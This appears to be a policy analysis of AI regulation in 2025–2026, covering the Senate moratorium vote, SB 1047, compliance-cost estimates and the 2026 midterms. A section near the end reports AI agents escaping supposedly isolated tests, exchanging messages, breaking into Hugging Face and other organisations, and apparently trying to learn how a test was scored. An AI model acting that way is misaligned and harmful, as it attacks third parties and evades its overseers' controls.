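The Senate gave no joint explanation for removing the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, but some senators who opposed the ban gave their own reasons. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment to remove it, said that states could "fight robocalls, deepfakes and provide safe autonomous vehicle laws" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). She had earlier called a proposed five-year version "just another giveaway to tech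 companies" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*).

Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the amendment, had negotiated that five-year version with Ted Cruz before the talks failed. She stressed her work with state legislators and parents in Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). In *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), a speech from early June, the Democratic senator Jeff Merkley objected that the House wanted to ban state regulation for ten years with no plan to deal with AI's risks.

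Senator Cantwell defended state laws by pointing to robocalls and deepfakes, which were already a problem in 2025, so missed AGI forecasts wouldn't weaken her reasons. This suggests that AI laws have many defenders who don't rely on forecasts. It is less reassuring for laws on the most capable models, because the harms those laws address affect fewer people's daily lives. Cantwell also argued that removing the moratorium on state laws would make room for a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership", so opponents of the moratorium could use the competitiveness argument too.

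These are only three of the 99 senators who voted to remove the ban. The vote took place five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, so disappointment with that model could not have affected it.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models, and companies that supply the computing power to train them, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill amid concern that it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

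Newsom took the danger seriously, writing that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting and that AI capabilities were growing "at an impressive pace". His main objection was that the bill selected models by the cost and amount of computation needed to develop them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model for sensitive purposes.

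That objection alone can't have been decisive, because exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models above a threshold of computing power. He may have found a crude threshold easier to accept in a law that mainly requires disclosure. But in his veto message he also noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public. Concern for the state's AI industry therefore explains the veto better than disappointment with AI does.

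The timing also counts against the hypothesis that missed forecasts weaken AI laws. Newsom rejected a safety bill a few months before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company knew how to build AGI. He signed another, SB 53, seven weeks after GPT-5 had made such claims unfashionable. SB 53 was much milder, so signing it doesn't prove that he had become more worried, but the loss of faith in imminent AGI did not stop California from passing it.

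In his veto message, Newsom asked for regulation based on "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence of how AI systems and their abilities are developing. The request is sensible, but it would make a law more dependent on forecasts. If analysts predicted rapid progress and it didn't come, opponents could argue that the law had lost its scientific basis.

### David Sacks and the disappointment with GPT-5

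Among powerful officials, the White House adviser David Sacks came closest to using failed forecasts directly, in a post published on the Saturday after GPT-5's release. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his argument. According to Sacks, people who feared catastrophe had expected the leading AI model to improve itself, leave its competitors far behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he argued, the best models scored similarly on tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming more specialised.

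Sacks was mostly attacking a prediction about how AGI would arrive, not when. His evidence doesn't settle that question. As Amadori and colleagues explain the theory, a runaway lead would begin only once AI systems can do most or all of the work of AI research, so companies could still overtake one another before then. A close contest also gives little reason to relax, since in the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues the leader takes fewer precautions when its rivals are close behind.

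Sacks did hedge his claim. He accepted that AI was improving strongly, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him saying the situation "could change". He also welcomed the competition between five American companies because he thought it helped the United States to win. His post therefore argued both that the pessimists had been wrong and that competition served the United States in its rivalry with other countries.

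Trump's order of December 2025 is the only major federal action against AI rules that could have followed from Sacks's post. Under the order, the task force that sues states must consult Sacks about which laws to challenge. Trump also told him and the president's science adviser to draft the proposal for Congress. Sacks had said publicly that the pessimists' forecasts had failed, so his influence over which state laws the government would challenge is probably the best evidence for the hypothesis so far.

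The evidence that missed forecasts have weakened any AI law is still thin. House Republicans voted to block state AI laws in May 2025, almost three months before Sacks's post, so the policy didn't need a failed forecast to get started. The executive order also left every state law in force. By January 2026, Fortune (2026) had reported Sacks's warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. If he thought pessimism was a danger to the country, he would probably have wanted lighter rules even if GPT-5 had been a great success.

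### Did safety laws do worse after August 2025?

New York's RAISE Act is the safety law most likely to have been weakened by the change of mood about AGI. In December 2025, four months after GPT-5's release, Governor Kathy Hochul demanded that legislators remove the act's ban on releasing dangerous models. If she had stopped believing in the danger, she would have had less reason to defend the ban against the companies that disliked it.

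The details don't fit that explanation well, though. The bill had lost its audit requirement before GPT-5 came out, and someone who thought the danger was imaginary would hardly have agreed to make companies fund a new state office to watch for it.

Elsewhere, laws on the most capable models did no worse after GPT-5 than before. In the year before its release in August 2025, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Trump revoked Biden's AI order. In the year after, Newsom signed SB 53, and the EU began to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on time. The White House helped stop Utah's safety bill in February 2026, but it had supported lighter regulation well before GPT-5 came out. With so few cases, one more veto could change this conclusion.

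A disappointing model had made the warnings less believable, but they regained credibility within a year because of an alarming one, Anthropic's Mythos.

### What the laws depend on

None of the laws discussed so far is written to take effect only once AGI is near, or to expire if AGI has not arrived by a certain year.

| Law | What brings a system or company under it | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Type of use or product | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
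| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 training operations, or a Commission decision | In force since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, and for most duties revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same thresholds as SB 53 | Starts in January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Software that materially influences important decisions | Due to start in January 2027 |
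| California SB 1047 | Amount and cost of computing used in training | Vetoed in 2024 |

All the dates are ordinary start dates that give companies time to prepare. If everybody agreed on 1 January 2028 that the AGI forecasts had been wrong, a developer in California would have the same duties as the day before. Legislators would have to vote to remove those duties, which takes more effort than letting a law expire.

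Computing thresholds rest on a different kind of forecast, that the models trained with the most computing power will be the most dangerous. Newsom objected to this assumption in 2024. Unlike a wrong guess about the date of AGI, a wrong guess about computing power could make a safety law useless even if legislators left it unchanged.

Forecasts could matter more when a law comes up for review or needs funding. New York's legislators could shrink the office that supervises developers, and EU institutions could refuse to pay for more staff at the AI Office. Neither step would require repealing a law, and both would be easier to take quietly if the danger seemed remote.

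### Why it is too early to tell

Few prominent forecasts have reached their dates. Amadori and colleagues collect several of them:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected his "country of geniuses" "as soon as 2026 or 2027".
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".
- The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 95% range of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence. He wrote this in 2023, so his range runs from 2028 to 2043.

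Some of these will be hard to prove wrong even then. "As soon as 2027" gives only the earliest possible date, and an event called plausible may not happen even if the forecast was sound. Bengio's range leaves plenty of time. But politicians and journalists will probably ignore these qualifications, and a law's defenders could lose credibility over a stronger prediction than the one they made.

People also disagree about what AGI means, which makes it harder to agree that a forecast has been missed. Goldman reports that by August 2025 Altman no longer found the term useful. In 2028, one group could announce that AGI had arrived while another mocked the people who had predicted it.

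Forecasts made in 2026 moved in different directions. In April, the forecasting group AI Futures brought forward its median date for an automated coder, a system that can do all of an AI company's programming. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI", which depends on passing a particular set of tests, moved later. The two milestones are different, so both changes could be right. They don't amount to a general collapse of confidence in short timelines, which the hypothesis would require.

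### A fair test

A fair test has to wait until a well-known forecast date has passed and most people agree that AGI hasn't arrived. The earliest sensible date is the end of 2027, because both Amodei and Aschenbrenner mentioned that year. Legislators need time to react, so researchers could run a preliminary test at the end of 2028 and a better one around 2030. If AGI arrives first, nobody will be able to run the test.

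Researchers should choose the forecasts and the laws in advance. Otherwise they might pick the forecast that failed most badly and the law that was weakened the most. They could then compare three groups of laws over the same period: safety laws on the most capable models, AI laws with other purposes, such as those on hiring, and laws on unrelated subjects that also affect companies with foreign competitors.

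If failed forecasts are the cause, the safety laws should be weakened more than the other two groups, mostly after the missed date. If rivalry is the cause, all three groups should be weakened, especially laws that are expensive for companies facing foreign competition. Both could be causes, in which case all three groups should be weakened, the safety laws most.

Comparing what legislators said about a safety law when they passed it and when they voted to weaken it would help show why they changed their minds. A legislator who cited imminent AGI the first time and failed predictions the second would be much better evidence than a general change in mood. Researchers could also interview legislators who no longer bothered to defend a law, since their silence would not appear in any record.

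Even a well-designed test will have few cases, because only a handful of governments have laws on the most capable models. A single serious accident could also strengthen all of those laws, whether or not the forecasts had been missed. Another EU delay to the high-risk rules before December 2027 would not count as evidence, because it would come too early to be a reaction to a missed 2027 date.

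## Do AI safety rules in fact reduce competitiveness?

Safety rules for the most capable AI models seem to cost developers very little compared with what they spend on the models. Broader AI laws can be a real burden for small companies. Nobody has measured how either kind of law affects a country's position in the AI race. The best-known estimates of the cost of regulation, by the European Commission and the American trade group CCIA, mostly concern other things.

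Whether safety rules reduce competitiveness affects how long a law is likely to last. Legislators can repeal a law because they believe a false argument, but better evidence may change their minds later. If the cost is real, companies pay it every year and will complain again whenever the law comes up for review. The law's defenders then have to reduce the cost or show that the protection is worth it. In the two-country game, the question is how much business a strict country actually loses.

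### The Commission's €5 billion

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) put the savings from its digital package at up to €5 billion by 2029. The staff document that accompanied the proposal calculates this total by adding about €1 billion of one-off savings to three years of recurring savings of up to €1.34 billion a year.

The AI Act changes make up about €1.29 billion of the total, or roughly a quarter. Nearly half comes from simpler rules on cookie banners, and another fifth from sparing some cloud companies the cost of renegotiating contracts. The European Commission estimated the AI savings for businesses as follows:

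| Proposed change | Saving per year | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ending firms' duty to ensure AI literacy | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies using AI, at €1,000 each |
| Delaying the high-risk rules until standards are ready | €68–204 million | 34% extra cost without standards, on €200–600 million a year |
| Simpler paperwork for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies, at €2,000 each |
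| Ending registration of systems judged not to be high-risk | €148,500 | 1,485 companies, at €100 each |

More than half of the AI savings therefore depend on a single rough guess that the literacy duty costs an average company €1,000 a year beyond the training it would provide anyway. If the true figure is €500, the AI savings fall from €1.29 billion to €0.95 billion, and the savings from the whole package fall from €5.05 billion to €4.7 billion.

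The 34% figure comes from a survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early. Two-fifths of them could not say how much more they would pay without standards. The Commission does not explain how it averaged the answers, but counting those companies as expecting no increase gives 34%. Leaving them out gives about 57%, so the Commission may have understated this cost. But it also counted the full saving for three years. The standards bodies hoped to finish the main standards by the end of 2026, and after that much of the extra cost would have disappeared without any change in the law.

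Companies will also save less than the Commission calculated, because legislators kept a weaker literacy duty and a shorter form of registration.

Even in full, the package's recurring savings are modest, at less than 0.2% of the €791 billion that the EU's information and communications technology sector added to the economy in 2022. Companies in other sectors would get much of the money. The calculation includes no savings for developers of general-purpose models from lighter safety duties. It also provides little information about competition with foreign rivals. The Commission's competitiveness check rated the package's effect on international competitiveness as weaker than its effect on costs, and the section it cited as evidence is about trade secrets.

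### CCIA's $600 billion

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that overriding state AI laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The paper appeared while Republican leaders were trying to add preemption to the defence bill.

The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper procurement. Wagener assumed, without offering evidence, that preemption would increase the use of AI among the government's professional contractors by 20%. He also assumed that AI makes workers 15% more productive. Multiplying the two gives a 3% productivity gain, which he applied to $1.3 trillion of contracts over ten years.

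The other $561 billion is tax revenue. Wagener started with a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university research group, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He spread the increase evenly over ten years, added up the extra GDP and assumed the government would collect 17.3% of it in taxes.

The forecast covers the whole effect of AI, but Wagener credited all of it to preemption, as though AI would add nothing to the economy if states kept their laws. If preemption accounts for half of the gain, the total falls to about $320 billion. In his procurement calculation, he assumed much less, that preemption raises AI use by only a fifth. Applying that fifth to the GDP forecast gives about $112 billion in taxes instead of $561 billion.

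Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the Penn Wharton researchers' own estimate was that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035, though they warned that it was too early to make such projections. Wagener's figure for preemption alone is 50% larger than their figure for all of AI. Part of the difference is timing, because they expect AI to boost growth most in the early 2030s.

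An earlier paper, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), put the gain from a similar policy at up to $269 billion. Between May and November, Wagener cut his assumption about AI's effect on productivity from 25% to 15%, yet the total more than doubled. In May he assumed a flat $120 billion of extra GDP a year, but in November he let the extra amount grow every year until it reached $659 billion.

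The tax assumption is uncertain too. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a model by Yale researchers in which slow AI growth hardly changes federal revenue in 2030. In the model, rapid growth adds $216 billion that year, even with a smaller share of national income going to workers. Wagener's figure for 2030 is $47 billion, well inside that range, so his total is not absurd as a guess about AI, but it is not an estimate of what state laws cost.

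His explanation of how differing laws could slow companies down is more plausible. Companies might spend time on separate versions of a product for each state, insurers might charge more to cover the legal risk, and one state's liability rule could keep a product off the national market. He expected each state to pass two or three AI laws a year that conflict with laws elsewhere.

Laws on frontier models have not developed that way so far. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that frontier AI rules in different places impose the same core duties, including assessing a model's dangerous abilities, reducing the risks and publishing a safety plan. METR (2026) likewise considers New York's law quite similar to California's, though New York requires more detailed safety plans.

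### What safety duties cost a large developer

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, is a rare attempt to estimate what such duties would cost for a single model. It used the strictest draft of the EU's rules on these models, a European Parliament proposal that did not become law in that form. It assumed that a company would need five extra employees for at least three months, all on San Francisco salaries, and would have to pay for a second outside evaluation after failing the first.

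For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the estimate comes to about €1.4 million:

- €644,000 for internal testing
- €410,000 for outside evaluation
- €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system

That is 0.07% of the roughly €2 billion the company would invest in the model. For a model a hundred times smaller, the cost is about €820,000, or 1.34% of the investment.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full price of the chips, although a company can reuse them for its next model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model of this size at around $100 million, which would raise the share to about 1.5%. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections that each model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, so even a compliance cost ten times the estimate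 would be at most about 1.5% of the total.

The Future Society wanted stricter rules and used its results to argue for them, so it had a reason to find low costs. It left out anything that leading companies already did voluntarily, which is reasonable when estimating the effect of a law but makes the costs look too low if rivals do none of it. It also gave no separate figure for protecting models from theft, which nearly all the frameworks in the CSIS comparison require. Such protection could cost far more than documentation, though a company with a billion-dollar model would want it anyway.

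American officials also expected low costs. Under Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the official estimate as 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. CCIA, TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce called this far too low. One technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. That is much more than the cost of 333 hours of a lawyer's time, but still very little for a company building frontier models.

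The table shows how much each estimate changes when one assumption is half as large.

| Estimate | Original result | Assumption halved | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, whole package to 2029 | €5.05 billion | Cost of AI literacy per company | €4.7 billion |
| Commission, AI changes to 2029 | €1.29 billion | Cost of AI literacy per company | €0.95 billion |
| CCIA, preemption to 2035 | $600 billion | Share of AI's growth due to preemption | $320 billion |
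| CCIA, preemption to 2035 | $600 billion | Extra AI use by federal contractors | $580 billion |
| The Future Society, model of 10^26 operations | 0.07% of investment | Size of the investment | 0.14% of investment |

If ten developers each released two such models a year, their combined cost would be about €28 million, based on The Future Society's figures. That is less than 7% of the annual savings the Commission expected businesses to make from its changes to AI rules.

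None of these figures includes delay, which could be the largest cost. If a company expects a new model to bring in €50 million a month, a rule that delays its release by one month could cost the company up to that much, about 35 times the compliance cost in The Future Society's estimate. Rivals would also have an extra month to catch up.

Disclosure laws such as SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act should cause little delay, but the release ban that New York removed could have held a model back for months. The safety rules that seem least likely to burden developers are also those that require the least of them, so they provide only weak evidence about how stricter rules would affect competitiveness.

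### What ordinary companies pay

Most companies affected by AI laws buy software from others or build one product. California has estimated what some of them would pay under new privacy rules, which overlap heavily with AI laws like Colorado's original act. The LessWrong post reports that telling people about automated decisions and letting them opt out would take a business 240 to 360 hours of programming, or about $21,900 to $32,800 in the first year. A risk assessment would cost another $6,768. In later years, both costs would fall to between 15% and 30% of these amounts.

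California estimated statewide first-year costs of $835 million for automated decisions and $207 million for risk assessments. The post's author thinks these figures are too low, partly because small businesses would have to hire consultants at higher rates. To check the estimates, the author asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their answers were mostly higher. This is weak evidence, since a chatbot has never filled in the forms. An official review of 200 American paperwork estimates gives a better reason for doubt, because it found large errors in both directions.

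Companies that make high-risk systems in the EU face higher costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites older estimates of up to €400,000 for some types of system, and up to 17% of a system's total cost. The biggest item can be a quality management system, which the Commission priced at about €330,000 in 2021. For a start-up that spends €2 million on its only product, a €1,000 training duty would be negligible, but a €330,000 quality management system would take a sixth of the budget. The same system would add less than 0.02% to the cost of developing a €2 billion model.

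A safety law can avoid most of this problem by applying only to companies above a threshold of computing power or revenue. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* counted fewer than ten developers worldwide with models trained using more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations. It proposed covering companies that modify an existing frontier model only if they use at least 15% of the computing power used to train it. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that much computing power would cost over $15 million, which no small company is likely to spend.

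Legislators can't easily exempt small firms from a law on hiring software, because a small firm's software can still reject thousands of applicants. But they can make compliance cheaper. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission estimated that about 7,000 more small companies would benefit from a simplified quality management system. The change would reduce a real cost while leaving the main protections in place.

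The largest claims of economic harm from broad AI laws are hard to verify. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a study by the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, which projected that the state's 2024 AI act would leave it with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, so the projection can't be tested.

### What happened after the GDPR

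The GDPR offers better evidence, because researchers could observe what companies did when it began to apply in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the market, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The economists also modeled how apps enter the market and how people choose them, and estimated that the GDPR would reduce the value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. That estimate doesn't include the value of better privacy.

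*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. In the EU, the number of deals per week fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. This comparison removes changes that affected both places, but it covers only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how authorities would apply the law.

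These large effects make it hard to claim that digital regulation never harms innovation, but they are a poor guide to rules on frontier models. The GDPR applies to Google but also to a student with a free app and no legal department. A law that applies only to a few companies, each spending hundreds of millions on a model, is unlikely to drive a third of them out of business. The results are more relevant to the EU's high-risk rules, which also apply to small developers.

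### Environmental rules and the Porter hypothesis

Economists have studied environmental rules for much longer than AI rules. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews research on how environmental rules affect trade, jobs, productivity, innovation and where companies build factories. It finds that a country that acts before its rivals can suffer small losses in the short run, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, the quality of local workers and closeness to customers have more influence than these rules on where companies invest.

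In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules could lead companies to innovate enough to recover part of the cost of complying, or even more than the full cost. This is the Porter hypothesis. Its weak form is that regulation leads to innovation, and its strong form is that the regulated companies end up better off. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that environmental rules do encourage cleaner technology, which supports the weak form, but that the gains were generally too small to cover what companies spent on complying.

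Porter and van der Linde pointed out that pollution is often wasted material, so a factory that pollutes less may also save money. AI companies have less reason to expect such gains from paperwork, because publishing a safety plan doesn't save anything comparable. Testing is more promising, because a developer that finds a fault before release avoids an expensive failure later, and its customers may trust the product more. Nobody has yet measured whether these gains cover the cost of testing.

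The comparison between factories and AI models is also uncertain, because moving a steelworks takes years, while a developer can withhold a model from a country in a day.

### Other reasons for Europe's lag

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", argues that regulation is not the main reason Europe has so few large technology companies. She points instead to European start-ups having less venture capital and having to deal with many national markets, to harsh bankruptcy laws that make founders more afraid to fail, and to the United States' greater success in attracting skilled immigrants.

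Amazon, Google and Facebook were already dominant before the GDPR took effect, which supports her view. It doesn't settle the matter, since Europe has had data protection rules since the 1990s. A European Investment Bank survey, which a consumer organisation cited at a Commission meeting on data rules, also gives her some support. European companies ranked a lack of skilled workers as their biggest obstacle, energy costs second and regulation fourth.

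Even if Bradford is right about the main causes, regulation can add to the problem. A start-up with little capital is less able to afford a €330,000 quality system than an American rival with rich investors, so scarce capital and the cost of compliance can make each other worse. Her argument is stronger against the claim that deregulation alone would let Europe catch up. Legislators may be starting with the AI law because they can delay it within months, while reforming 27 bankruptcy laws would take many years.

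### Abiri's three premises

Abiri uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead in AI. He argues that the idea depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a technological lead will last, that regulation slows innovation a great deal, and that faster innovation makes the country more secure overall.

His case against the first is that AI capabilities spread within months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Most of the leading Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download them, so the gap is also a rough measure of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

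But a country can stay seven months ahead for years if it keeps advancing as fast as its rivals. Abiri does not fully distinguish this overall lead, which may last, from the short lead in any one capability. The effect of a rule depends on what it slows. If every new American model has to wait a month for testing, the lead shrinks once, from seven months to six. If a rule makes research 5% slower, the lead shrinks by more than half a month every year and would be gone in about twelve years. Present safety laws don't restrict research in that way, though a pause on training would.

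On the second premise, Abiri says that well-designed rules often help companies, and that investors prefer markets with clear rules. He writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". Tesla made money by selling credits to carmakers that missed their emission targets, but both companies also had government support. The rules that helped them were also expensive for their competitors. His claim about investment is hard to accept for AI, since the United States attracts most AI investment without a national AI law. The GDPR studies are evidence against his view, while the review of environmental rules and the low cost of frontier duties support the weaker claim that carefully targeted rules do little harm.

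For the third premise, he considers threats over successive periods, starting with cyberattacks and misinformation, then biological weapons, and finally AGI that nobody can control. In each case he thinks a country without oversight would produce dangerous tools that its enemies could soon use too. His argument fits poorly with the belief that deregulation makes a country safer, and the Trump administration seems to have accepted part of his argument when it set up voluntary reviews of new models after Mythos.

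Fast diffusion also weakens his own case. If rivals develop the same abilities within seven months and don't adopt similar safety rules, American rules can only delay the danger. Seven months is still useful if companies and governments use it to fix the weaknesses a new model can exploit.

### The claim that foreign rules help China

Wooster (2026) argues the opposite in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. She says American companies spend money and engineers' time complying with rules written by US allies, while Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home. Her main example is Meta, which spent 590,000 hours, equal to a year's work by 355 engineers, complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online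 platforms.

The burden is real, but 355 people is about 0.5% of Meta's workforce at the end of 2024. The figure of 355 comes from a factsheet by CCIA, which represents Meta. Meta is also rich enough to hire more people, although it can't quickly replace its best AI researchers if it has to assign them to compliance.

Wooster's strongest evidence of unequal treatment is that the Digital Markets Act covers five American companies and only one Chinese service. She adds that American companies have paid 83% of all GDPR fines but provide only 10% of the EU's imports of information technology services. The comparison is not very informative, because fines depend on the offence and the size of the company, and American platforms hold data on most Europeans. Chinese companies are not exempt from fines either, and in May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million.

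She also cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that the worldwide market share of Chinese language models rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek gave away a good model that was cheap to run, which explains the sudden rise better than European regulation does. The largest gains were in developing countries, where the EU's rules do not apply.

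None of her main figures concerns AI safety rules. She mentions the AI Act's maximum fines but does not estimate the cost of complying. Her case is stronger for rules that make companies hold products back. For example, Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure how the Digital Markets Act would apply.

Release dates could provide more direct evidence than estimates of hours. Researchers could record when each developer releases the same model in the United States and in the EU, and compare the gap between the two dates before and after the general-purpose rules took effect in August 2025. If the gap has grown, and if developers blame the safety duties rather than privacy or competition law, the rules are delaying their releases. Otherwise, the claim that such rules hold companies back would be much harder to defend.

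## What has stopped or reversed the weakening of AI laws?

Break-ins by AI agents and public hostility to the industry made American politicians more willing to regulate AI in the second half of 2026. By early December, this had changed what people said much more than it had changed the law. The main new federal rule that companies had to obey restricted China's access to chips, so rivalry with China was also strengthening some AI rules, not only weakening them.

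### The break-ins and the companies' response

In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

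These incidents gave politicians a reason to regulate AI that did not depend on forecasts. A senator who thinks AGI is fifty years away can still object when a company's software breaks into somebody else's computers. The incidents also complicated the argument that regulation harms competitiveness, because a rule that prevented the attack on Hugging Face would have protected one technology company while restricting another.

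The leading developers changed their public position in September. Reuters reported on the 9th that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay proposing three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. A company can admit evaluators without losing much ground to its rivals, but coordination requires those rivals to agree. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that the industry didn't need to slow down.

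People who call for national AI rules may want those rules to be light. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, a campaign network that wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, describes the message from some AI leaders as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

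Pressure from employees had a more concrete effect. Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after his company's staff objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

### Trump's answer

President Trump rejected new guardrails in mid-September, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that he expects AGI soon.

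The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and create a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce these promises. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits of the largest developers by law from 2028. The accord could still help such laws, because a company that has already hired an auditor has less to lose if the law requires one. But it could also give legislators an excuse to wait. The outcome will depend partly on whether the auditors publish anything that outsiders can check.

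### What voters said about AI

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, taking at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Polls seem to disagree about how much AI affected the result. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI, at 1%, was the "bottom option" among the issues that drove people's votes in his firm's polling.

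The pollsters measured different things. A voter can call many issues major but usually has only one main reason for a vote. About nine in ten voters told CBS News (2026) that government corruption was a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living. By comparison, 56% is not exceptional. Someone who chose the economy as the main issue could also have disliked a data centre planned nearby. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one.

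Opposition to data centres is also different from support for AI safety laws. The side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. The researchers asked respondents to explain this in their own words, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A legislator could satisfy most of these people with rules on water and power bills.

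The same researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, after allowing for party loyalty, ideology and demographics. That doesn't show whether the opposition or the voting plans came first, because some voters may have turned against data centres when the Democrats they already supported campaigned against them.

The evidence of support for safety rules is better. In NBC's poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In that poll, most Americans accepted a trade-off that the White House rejects, though support might fall if the question mentioned losing to China.

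### What the new Congress can do

The Democrats will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both houses, usually 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Republicans can't override state AI laws without Democratic help either, so a stalemate would leave those laws in place.

Keith describes a December panel at which none of the three speakers was confident that a comprehensive federal AI law would pass within a year, though the technology industry's representative expected some movement. States may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose safety bill failed after the White House opposed it, plans to bring it back.

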